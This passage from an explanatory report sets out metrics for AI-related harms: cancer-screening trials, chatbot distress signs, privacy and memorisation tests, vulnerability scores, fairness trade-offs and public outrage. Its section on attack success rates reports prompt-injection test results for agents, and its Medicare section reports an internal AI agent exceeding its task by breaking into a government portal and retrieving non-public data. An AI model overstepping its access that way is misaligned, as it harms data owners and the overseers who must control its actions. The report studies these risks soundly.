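| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later as interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the trial's chosen margin, but not that it was better. Sensitivity looked more favourable because every extra cancer found at screening raises it, including any that would not have harmed the patient. Finding the extra cancers early may still have been useful, if some of them would have become dangerous after the follow-up ended. Only longer follow-up can settle that, and deaths from breast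 cancer would be an even better metric.

A hospital buying such a system should ask for results like these as well as accuracy figures. It should also check how its own staff use the system, since a correct alert does not help the patient if the doctor ignores it.

### Psychological harm from chatbots

Psychological harm is harder to count because it often leaves no record, and developers mostly count signs of distress in conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of weekly users who showed each of three kinds of sign. The approximate numbers below apply those shares to the more than 800 million weekly users the company had at the time.

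| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These counts of people who may be in distress do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. US health surveys find that about 5% of adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any service this large would have many such conversations even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health.

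The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. If 500 of a million users are suicidal, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The company would report a rate of 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.05%. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in method could change its figures significantly.

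A second metric is how often a chatbot responds badly to someone in distress. The developer has more direct control over this, but deciding which responses are bad takes judgement. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The metric is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a bad response may do none and one that seems kind may encourage a lonely person to withdraw further from friends.

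Researchers can measure the harm more directly by questioning users over time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and measured their loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. At the end, people who had used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it.

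Heavy use may have made those people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Cause is also hard to establish in individual cases. A transcript may show a chatbot encouraging someone's delusion, which is good evidence of a hazard, but nobody can observe what would have happened to that person without the chatbot. The relevant data is also usually split between developers, who have the conversations, and hospitals, which have the medical records.

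Larger randomised trials would help measure common harms such as loneliness, but detecting rare harms would take enormous numbers of participants. If 0.5% of a population attempts suicide each year and a chatbot raises this to 0.55%, researchers would need to follow about 330,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Across 100 million users, the same increase would mean 50,000 more attempts a year. Until someone runs such a trial, an assessor should record the effect on suicide attempts as "not measured", and report signs of distress, bad responses and measured changes in users' health on separate lines.

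## Measuring loss of privacy and security

Loss of privacy has no natural unit, unlike physical harm, which can be counted in deaths or injuries. Assessors use metrics that measure three things: how much data leaked, how likely it is that someone can identify a person or work out a private fact about them, and what happened to that person afterwards.

In this invented example, a taxi company has three data leaks. The first exposes passengers' app settings, such as their language and preferred temperature. The second exposes trip histories without names. The third exposes a list of named passengers who travelled to an addiction clinic, and someone sends it to the passengers' employers.

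| | Settings leak | Trip leak | Clinic leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records exposed, one per passenger | **2,000,000** | 50,000 | 300 |
| Chance that a stranger could identify each passenger | 0.1% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected number of identifiable passengers | 2,000 | **40,000** | 300 |
| Passengers who lost a job or a relationship | 0 | 5 | **45** |

Each of the three leaks is the worst on a different metric. Ranking them only by number of records would put the clinic leak last, although it did by far the most damage to people's lives.

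Record counts also depend on how a company stores its data. If this company kept a separate record of every trip and the average passenger had taken 40, the trip leak would contain 2 million records, as many as the settings leak, but the count of people affected would not change.

Companies can usually count records within days, which helps to explain why those figures are so common. The last row takes much longer to fill in, and its figures are probably always too low. People who lose a job may never find out that their employer saw the list, or may not want to tell a researcher if they do.

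### The chance of identifying someone

Deleting names from a dataset often leaves enough information to identify people. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, illustrates this with five people's gender, age and taste in music. Peter is the only one aged 51, so anyone who knows his age can find his row with certainty. Sara and Lisa are both women who like metal, so someone who knows this about Sara has a 50% chance of picking her row. Both results exceed the 40% limit that Enríquez sets for the example. Enríquez puts the chance of identifying Sara from her age at 20%, but four of the five people are aged 20, so the chance is 25%, which is still within the limit.

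These percentages apply only to this dataset. Peter would not be the only 51-year-old among 50,000 passengers, but a trip history contains far more detail than an age. Suppose an analyst sorts 50,000 passengers by home district (10 options), work district (10) and usual hour of travel (24). There are 2,400 combinations, with an average of about 21 passengers in each. Adding one more regular destination, with 100 options, makes 240,000 combinations. That is more than the number of passengers, so many passengers will be the only person in their combination.

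Someone can also learn a private fact about a person without identifying that person's row. Sara and Lisa, both 20, are the only women in the data. Someone who knows Sara's age and gender cannot tell which of the two rows is hers, but still learns that she likes metal music because both rows list it. If both rows instead listed the same medical condition, the chance of identifying Sara's row would still be 50%, but the chance of learning her diagnosis would be 100%. Assessors should report the two chances separately.

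### Differential privacy

The chance of identifying someone depends on what the attacker already knows, which an assessor can only guess. Differential privacy avoids the guess by limiting how much any one person's data can affect what a company publishes. It is a property of the procedure that produces a result, such as a published statistic or a trained model. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of outputs *S*:

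Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*]

Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee.

Companies usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose 120 passengers went to the clinic in March, and someone already knows who 119 of them were. An exact total would tell him whether Sara was the last one. If the company adds Laplace-distributed noise with an average size of 1/ε, he can't be sure. The table shows what he could learn at three values of ε.

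| ε | Largest change in the probability of any output | Highest level a 50% suspicion about Sara could reach | Chance that rounding the published number gives the true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 39% |
| 8 | 2,980 times | 99.97% | 98% |

The third column uses the attacker's odds. A 50% suspicion means odds of 1 to 1, and the published result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 they can rise to 2.7 to 1, or 73%. At ε = 8 the guarantee allows near certainty, and the attacker would reach it if the published result were a simple count. For more complicated outputs, such as a trained model, the real leak may be far smaller than ε allows. A high ε therefore means that the company has proved little protection, but it doesn't show that the data are easy to extract.

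An assessor should ask what a value of ε covers. If the guarantee protects a single trip at ε = 1, a passenger who took eight trips has a weaker guarantee of ε = 8. The values also add up over time, so eight monthly reports at ε = 1 that include the same passenger can together reach ε = 8.

The guarantee does not cover every loss of privacy. A thief could still copy the original records from the company's computers. People could also draw inferences from general patterns. If the data show that nearly everyone who travels to a certain address on Tuesday mornings attends a support group, people can infer that a passenger who makes the same trip attends it too, even if that passenger's record was never in the dataset. The guarantee also does not address whether the company should have collected the records.

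### Testing whether a model has memorised its training data

AI models can also leak data by reproducing text from their training data. To test for this, researchers give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. They commonly use a beginning and an ending of 50 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports the percentage of passages whose endings the model reproduces exactly. A model that does this for 37 of 5,000 passages scores 0.74%.

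Estimates made in this way vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier figures of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. Estimation is difficult partly because a model can complete a predictable sentence that it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this effect by testing OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and a control group of 5,000 passages from entries dated after the data ended.

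| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from the later passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

With short endings, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was no more than the model would achieve on text it had never seen. With long endings, almost none was. Cooper and colleagues then used the probability that the model gave to each ending, instead of checking only its most likely answer. They set a threshold that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass. After subtracting false positives, 2.64% of the long endings counted as memorised, compared with 1.06% of the short ones, even though the test with long endings had the lower raw score.

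Text that a model has memorised can be very hard to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if a few tokens could differ. For a passage at the strictest threshold in the study, a person would need about 3 billion trillion attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. For privacy, the share that someone could realistically extract is usually more useful than the share memorised, which matters more in a dispute about whether a company used certain data at all.

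These percentages don't measure harm, since reproducing Wikipedia text hurts nobody but reproducing one medical letter could ruin a person's life. They may not apply to private data either, because models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a private letter probably appears once. Requiring an exact match is also a poor test for private data, since a reply that gave someone's full address with one comma changed would not count as a leak.

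Companies that train a model on customers' messages can test whether it memorises short secrets, such as door codes, by adding a made-up code to the training data. After training, they rank every possible code by the probability the model assigns it. With a million possible codes, the made-up code's "exposure" is log₂(1,000,000 ÷ rank). If it ranks first, its exposure is about 20, and the model has clearly memorised it. If it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1, about what chance would produce. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes exposure metrics of this kind as a complement to extraction tests.

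A low score on any of these tests is weak evidence of safety. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model may still contain a passage their test failed to extract, because a different prompt might extract it.

### When privacy depends on context

Some critics object to all of these metrics, arguing that privacy depends on who receives information and in what setting. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, uses the term "contextual integrity" for the principle that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, a taxi company has to know that a passenger is going to a clinic. She may not mind if it tells her doctor, but she may lose her job if it tells her employer. Both disclosures involve one record about one fully identifiable person, so the first two kinds of metric give the same result.

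A related objection is that privacy is a right. Filming someone at home without permission wrongs them even if nobody ever watches the footage, and putting a number on that wrong may suggest that enough convenience for other people could make up for it.

Assessors can answer much of the first objection with a constructed scale whose levels describe what happened to the person and who found out. The scale below is invented, and so are the figures, which divide the passengers in the trip and clinic leaks among its levels.

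| Level | What happened to the person | Trip leak | Clinic leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their data left the setting in which they shared it, but nobody is known to have connected it with them | 49,000 | 0 |
| 2 | A stranger read it and knew whose it was | 900 | 0 |
| 3 | An employer, relative or other person with power over their life learned something they had kept private | 95 | 255 |
| 4 | They lost a job, a home, a relationship or their safety | 5 | 45 |

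The clinic leak now looks worse at levels 3 and 4, which matter most. Level 1 also gives some weight to the objection about rights, because it counts people who lost control of their data even if nothing else happened to them. However, the level numbers only rank severity. Adding them up would make the trip leak look worse again, with a score of 51,105 compared with 945 for the clinic leak.

The people affected should help write the levels. An assessor might see no harm in a stranger learning that someone visited a bar, but a passenger whose family forbids alcohol could be in danger if their family found out.

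Some people think that certain uses of data are wrong whatever the benefits. A scale cannot satisfy them, but requiring a system to meet conditions before anyone scores it comes closer to doing so. Enríquez suggests asking whether a developer has explicit consent and clear purposes for using personal data, and whether it respects people's legal rights over that data. A developer that fails any of these tests should not be able to make up for it with a good score elsewhere.

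Enríquez also complains that privacy assessments have mostly become box-ticking, and proposes using regulators' past sanctions to estimate how badly a violation affects people, since regulators have to judge this anyway. This method draws on real cases, but regulators punish only the violations they discover, and a penalty can reflect a company's size and conduct as well as the harm to its victims. Sanctions are therefore more useful for checking a constructed scale than for replacing it.

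### Vulnerability scores

The security line of an assessment covers weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, because injuries, leaks and losses from attacks belong under safety, privacy and finances. The usual metric for a single software flaw is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. Scores of 4.0 to 6.9 are labelled "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 or more "critical".

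In version 3.1, which is still the most widely used, the basic score for a flaw that affects only one system is the sum of two parts, up to a maximum of 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* are the effects on confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system works). Each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four values reflect how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw. Suppose anyone on the internet can read a taxi company's trip records, without a password or any help from staff. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6 and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9, which gives a score of 7.5, or "high".

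The score would be 7.5 whether the database held ten test accounts or 5 million real trip histories. An equally accessible flaw that let outsiders change the cars' braking commands, without reading any data or shutting anything down, would also score 7.5, because integrity has the same weight as confidentiality. Users can adjust the score for how important a system is to them, but the basic score describes only the flaw, not the people who depend on the system. Khlaaf argues more broadly that an assessment of harm has to consider what a system does to its surroundings, whereas security methods protect the system from them.

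CVSS has practical problems too. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that organisations interpret its criteria differently, and that the part of the score meant to track changing threats depends on manual updates. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS with three other scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. The four systems' scores agreed very little, even about which flaws were most urgent.

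Some disagreement is reasonable, because the systems measure different things. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, for example, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. But its predictions were poor. Of the flaws that a US government agency listed as exploited, fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% before they were listed. CVSS tended to give those flaws higher scores, although it is not designed to predict attacks.

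Security specialists are now adapting CVSS to AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in 2026. AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, such as whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1.

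Increase = (10 − CVSS score) × (total for the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + increase) × mitigation factor

In one OWASP example, a flaw in an agent's memory has a CVSS score of 5.8. The features total 7.5, and the threat multiplier is 0.97 because a working method of attack exists. The increase is therefore (10 − 5.8) × (7.5 ÷ 10) × 0.97 = 3.1. With weak safeguards, this raises the score to 8.9 and the rating from "medium" to "high."

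The increase makes sense in principle because a flaw can do more damage in an agent that can send emails and delete files. But the formula pushes most scores towards the top, so they give a company little help in deciding what to fix first. In the first seven of OWASP's worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4 and two are "critical", while the AIVSS scores range from 8.9 to 10.0 and six are "critical".

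The mitigation factor lowers the score. It is 1.0 for weak safeguards and 0.67 for strong ones, so no flaw with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, or "medium", even if it would give an attacker complete control. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. Until then, a company can move a flaw down two bands by rating its own safeguards as strong. Assessors should also report the score without the mitigation factor. OWASP warns against averaging the scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in risk as the step from 9 to 10.

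### Attack success rates

Vulnerability scores suit flaws that someone can find and repair. Many weaknesses of language models don't come from a single faulty line of code, and the same attack may fail nine times and work the tenth. Developers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that produce the behaviour the developers are trying to prevent.

The success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The second column of the table shows how quickly this chance grows with *n*. The third column shows a system with the same average rate of 1%, in which one attack in every hundred always works and the other 99 never do.

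| Attempts with the same attack | Every attack works 1% of the time | One attack in 100 always works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

Real systems fall between these extremes. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a public report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6 included tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rate would have passed 78.6% within ten attempts. Some attacks evidently had almost no chance of working, even when repeated many times. Safeguards lowered the success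 rate within 200 attempts to 57.1%.

The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. That is much better, but if the attempts were independent, the result is still consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 1.5%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how comparisons go wrong when the number of attempts differs. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another, and concluded that the first was more effective. But the 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. A company that tested its own product once per request and compared the result with a rival's best-of-392 figure would make the same mistake, and its product would look safer than it was.

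Success rates also depend on how the attack reaches the system. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat. For attacks hidden in material that the model processed while working as an agent, the average was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 3.32% and 2.94% for these hidden attacks. The first figure is more relevant to a taxi company whose assistant only answers typed questions, but the second matters more if the assistant also reads incoming email. At 3.77%, 1,000 malicious emails a year would lead to about 38 successful attacks, assuming that real attacks are about as effective as those in the test.

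Developers sometimes also report a ranking. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. This suggests progress, but a buyer would still need the attack success rate and the number of attempts to estimate how many attacks would succeed.

Developers often use another AI model to judge whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%. A judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly can still produce failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, if it raises more false alarms about the first and misses more failures by the second. Developers should therefore check the judge against human decisions separately for each system.

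The test requests can be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a published set of supposedly forbidden requests, and found only one whose answer would clearly break the relevant policy. A model that answered only the other nine would have a 90% "attack success rate" without clearly breaking the policy.

Even an accurate attack success rate doesn't measure what a successful attacker can reach. If the taxi company's assistant can only look up opening hours, 38 successful attacks a year may harm nobody. But a single successful attack could expose every passenger who went to the clinic if the assistant can open trip histories and send emails. The company can limit that damage by restricting the assistant's access, though this wouldn't change its attack success rate.

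## Measuring harm to communities and community outrage

An AI-enabled system can harm a community without injuring anyone or exposing any records. It may treat one group of residents worse than another, or make people angry because nobody consulted them before deploying it. Analysts usually measure unequal treatment by comparing the system's decisions or errors across groups. To measure anger, they rely on surveys and signs of protest such as complaints and cancelled projects.

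### Why fairness metrics conflict

Suppose a court uses software to rate each defendant's risk of being arrested again within two years as high or low. There are three common standards for judging whether the software treats two groups equally.

Demographic parity means the tool rates the same share of each group as high risk. The bank's disparate impact ratio tests for this, using loan approvals instead of risk ratings.

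The tool has equal error rates if its false-positive rate and its miss rate are each the same across groups. The false-positive rate is the share of people with no later arrest whom the tool rated high risk. The miss rate is the share of people with a later arrest whom it rated low risk.

Equal predictive value means that a high-risk rating is equally reliable in each group. If 80% of the defendants rated high-risk in one group are later arrested, the same should be true of 80% in the other group.

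The table shows invented results for 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. A group's base rate is the share of its defendants who were later arrested.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a later arrest (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Rated high risk, later arrest | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high risk, no later arrest | 100 | 40 |
| Share rated high risk | 50% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
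| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | **20%** (100 of 500) | **5%** (40 of 800) |

The predictive values and miss rates are equal. But among defendants who are not later arrested, those in Group 1 are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating. The tool also fails demographic parity.

The gap in false-positive rates follows from arithmetic. In Group 1, a 20% miss rate means 400 correct high-risk ratings. If those make up 80% of all high-risk ratings, there must be 100 wrong ones, and they fall on the 500 people with no later arrest. In Group 2, 40 wrong ratings fall on 800 people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, where *p* is the base rate and PPV is the predictive value:

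False-positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

Here the second and third terms are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The first term is 1 for Group 1 and 0.25 for Group 2, so their false-positive rates are 20% and 5%. If base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal predictive values must therefore have unequal false-positive rates, unequal miss rates or both.

The same formula explains much of the argument over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values and equal miss rates, those base rates would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, and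 under the formula a lower miss rate raises the false-positive rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions for tools that give probabilities. The first is that the probabilities should be accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people who get a score of 30% do reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend should too. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a judge would not avoid the problem.

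The court in the example could equalize the error rates by raising Group 2's false-positive rate to 20%. That would rate 120 more people with no later arrest as high risk and help nobody in Group 1. A high-risk rating would then be right 80% of the time for Group 1 and 50% of the time for Group 2. The court could instead rate fewer people in Group 1 as high risk, but it would miss more of the people who reoffend. To reach demographic parity by rating 500 people from Group 2 as high risk, it would have to include at least 300 with no later arrest. Chouldechova considers demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to hiring and university admissions.

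An assessor can make the choice easier by working out how each type of mistake affects people. Chouldechova multiplies the difference in false-positive rates by the extra penalty that follows a high-risk rating. If the rating adds ten months to a sentence, people in Group 1 with no later arrest serve an average of 1.5 months more than their counterparts in Group 2 (10 × 0.15). If the rating leads to job training, a false positive does little harm and the miss rate matters more, because the people missed go without help. The assessor should report all the rates but judge the system mainly on the mistake that hurts people most.

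People may consider a tool unfair even if its error rates are equal. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the US about automated decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. In three of the four settings, participants significantly preferred a human decision, and they valued a person's ability to consider what data leave out. Some also called a system unfair because it put privacy at risk or because someone could manipulate it. Comparing error rates would reveal none of these objections. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) similarly argues that heated disputes about algorithmic bias hide deeper worries about dehumanisation.

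### Sandman's formula

Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, summarises such reactions in a formula:

Risk = Hazard + Outrage

"Hazard" here means the expected damage, and "outrage" covers everything else about a risk that upsets people. The formula is meant to explain why a community may fight a project that engineers consider safe. It isn't meant for calculation, because deaths and anger have no common unit. In a 2011 interview, Sandman said the correlation between how dangerous a risk is and how upsetting it is was "exceedingly low".

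Covello and Sandman's 2001 article *Risk Communication: Evolution and Revolution* lists 20 factors that make a risk less acceptable. Eight of them appear below with invented examples.

| Factor | People accept a risk less readily when… | Example from a taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | someone imposes it on them | Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with the cars |
| Control | other people control it | A passenger cannot take the wheel |
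| Familiarity | it is unfamiliar | A car stops dead where a human driver would creep forward |
| Fairness | it seems unfair, or the process does | The company tests in a poor district and sells rides in a rich one |
| Benefits | they cannot see who gains, or doubt the gains | Residents get more traffic while the fares go to another state |
| Trust | they distrust the organisation responsible | The company kept quiet about an earlier crash |
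| Effects on children | it threatens children in particular | The cars wait outside a school |
| Reversibility | nobody can undo the harm | Footage of a resident's home spreads online |

Several of the 20 factors match the rating scales in the psychometric studies. Some also overlap with attributes that an assessor may already have listed. For example, an assessor who measures unequal treatment and then adds an outrage score could count the same unfairness twice. The factors for catastrophic potential and accident history similarly overlap with safety.

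Low outrage is not evidence of safety, either. Most people are used to driving and feel in control of it, so tens of thousands of road deaths a year cause less anger than the outrage factors would predict for a new technology that killed as many people. Sandman therefore advises communicators to alarm people who are calm about a serious danger, as well as to reduce outrage that is out of proportion to the danger.

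### How to measure outrage

Analysts have at least five metrics of outrage, and each has a serious weakness.

| Metric | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | How many people object, including those who stay silent | Answers depend on the wording, and mild dislike can count the same as fury |
| Complaints | Which events annoyed someone enough to report them | A company can reduce the number by making complaints harder to file |
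| Formal objections | How far opponents have organised | Objecting takes time, money and often a lawyer |
| Permits withdrawn | Whether a regulator stopped the system | Regulators need legal grounds, which may have nothing to do with anger |
| Projects cancelled | Whether opponents had enough power to stop something | Developers also cancel projects because costs rise or demand falls |

Surveys are usually the best starting point because the other four metrics depend on a community's power as well as its anger. A wealthy suburb can hire a planning lawyer, while a poorer district that is just as angry may never file an objection. But a survey needs more than one yes-or-no question. The TechRadar headline *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* doesn't distinguish people who mildly prefer another use for the land from people who would sue. It would help to ask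 how strongly people object, why, and what they have done about it.

A survey should also include a comparison group, to separate the system's effect from other causes of outrage. In a hypothetical example, the share of residents who are angry about driverless taxis rises from 20% to 45% in the year after a service opens. In a similar district with no taxis, it rises from 20% to 30% because of a crash in the national news. The local service therefore probably accounts for about 15 points of the 25-point rise.

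Formal objections are hard to add up because they represent different numbers of people. According to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023), the city had asked a state regulator to set safety requirements before letting driverless cars expand there. In a count of objections, this request would count once, as would a letter from a single resident. The city has more than 800,000 residents, but its request doesn't show how many of them agreed.

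### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after someone asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

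The measured damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, so the expected number of identifiable people was zero. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). In November, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also described the direct implications as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that don't report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

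Several of Sandman's factors help explain the reaction. One was trust, since OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and then used an address meant for public tip-offs. Familiarity and control also mattered. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Marles said that this was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the government's systems, and that the agent "wasn't asked to" do it.

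Another explanation, from Slovic's *Perception of risk*, is that people treat some accidents as signals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it led to enormous costs because people took it as a sign that the industry did not understand or control its technology. Albanese made a similar point when he warned that an incident like this could have more serious implications elsewhere. Such a warning is partly a forecast, so an assessor can test it by asking how often agents exceed their instructions and how many other government systems they could enter. The answers belong in the likelihood estimates for privacy and safety.

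However, ministers' statements are weak evidence of how angry the public was. The government's security agencies had failed to notice the breach, so the government had its own reasons to draw attention to OpenAI's conduct.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. The taxi also hit her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision (Fortune, 2024), and the taxi began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

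Public outrage followed, and 22 days after the crash California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the department's findings that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. It does not list public anger among the grounds, so the suspension is not clear evidence that one injury set off a reaction out of proportion to the damage.

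The complaint about misrepresentation concerned a meeting on 3 October. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover and that this made it harder to evaluate the cars' safety. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and later filed the firm's report with another state regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials that day. Staff planned to play a full video of the crash without explaining it, but poor internet connections probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Staff were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024),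 the investigators found no intent to deceive and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, among other failings.

Using the lost permits as a measure of outrage would count safety twice. The single injury also understates the danger, because other cars with the same software could presumably have made the same mistake. Some of the reaction, however, had little to do with the injury. Regulators would have had less reason to distrust Cruise if it had described the dragging at its first meetings, even though the pedestrian's injuries would have been just as serious.

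### Opposition to data centres

Data centres are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition in the US blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion from January to March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states. The project figures fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion for April to June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

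The number of projects fell by 40%, but people may have been just as angry. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes state and local governments restricting data centres before anyone has proposed one, and links to New York's announcement of a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) centres. Opponents cannot block a project that nobody proposes, so a moratorium could reduce the count even as opposition grows.

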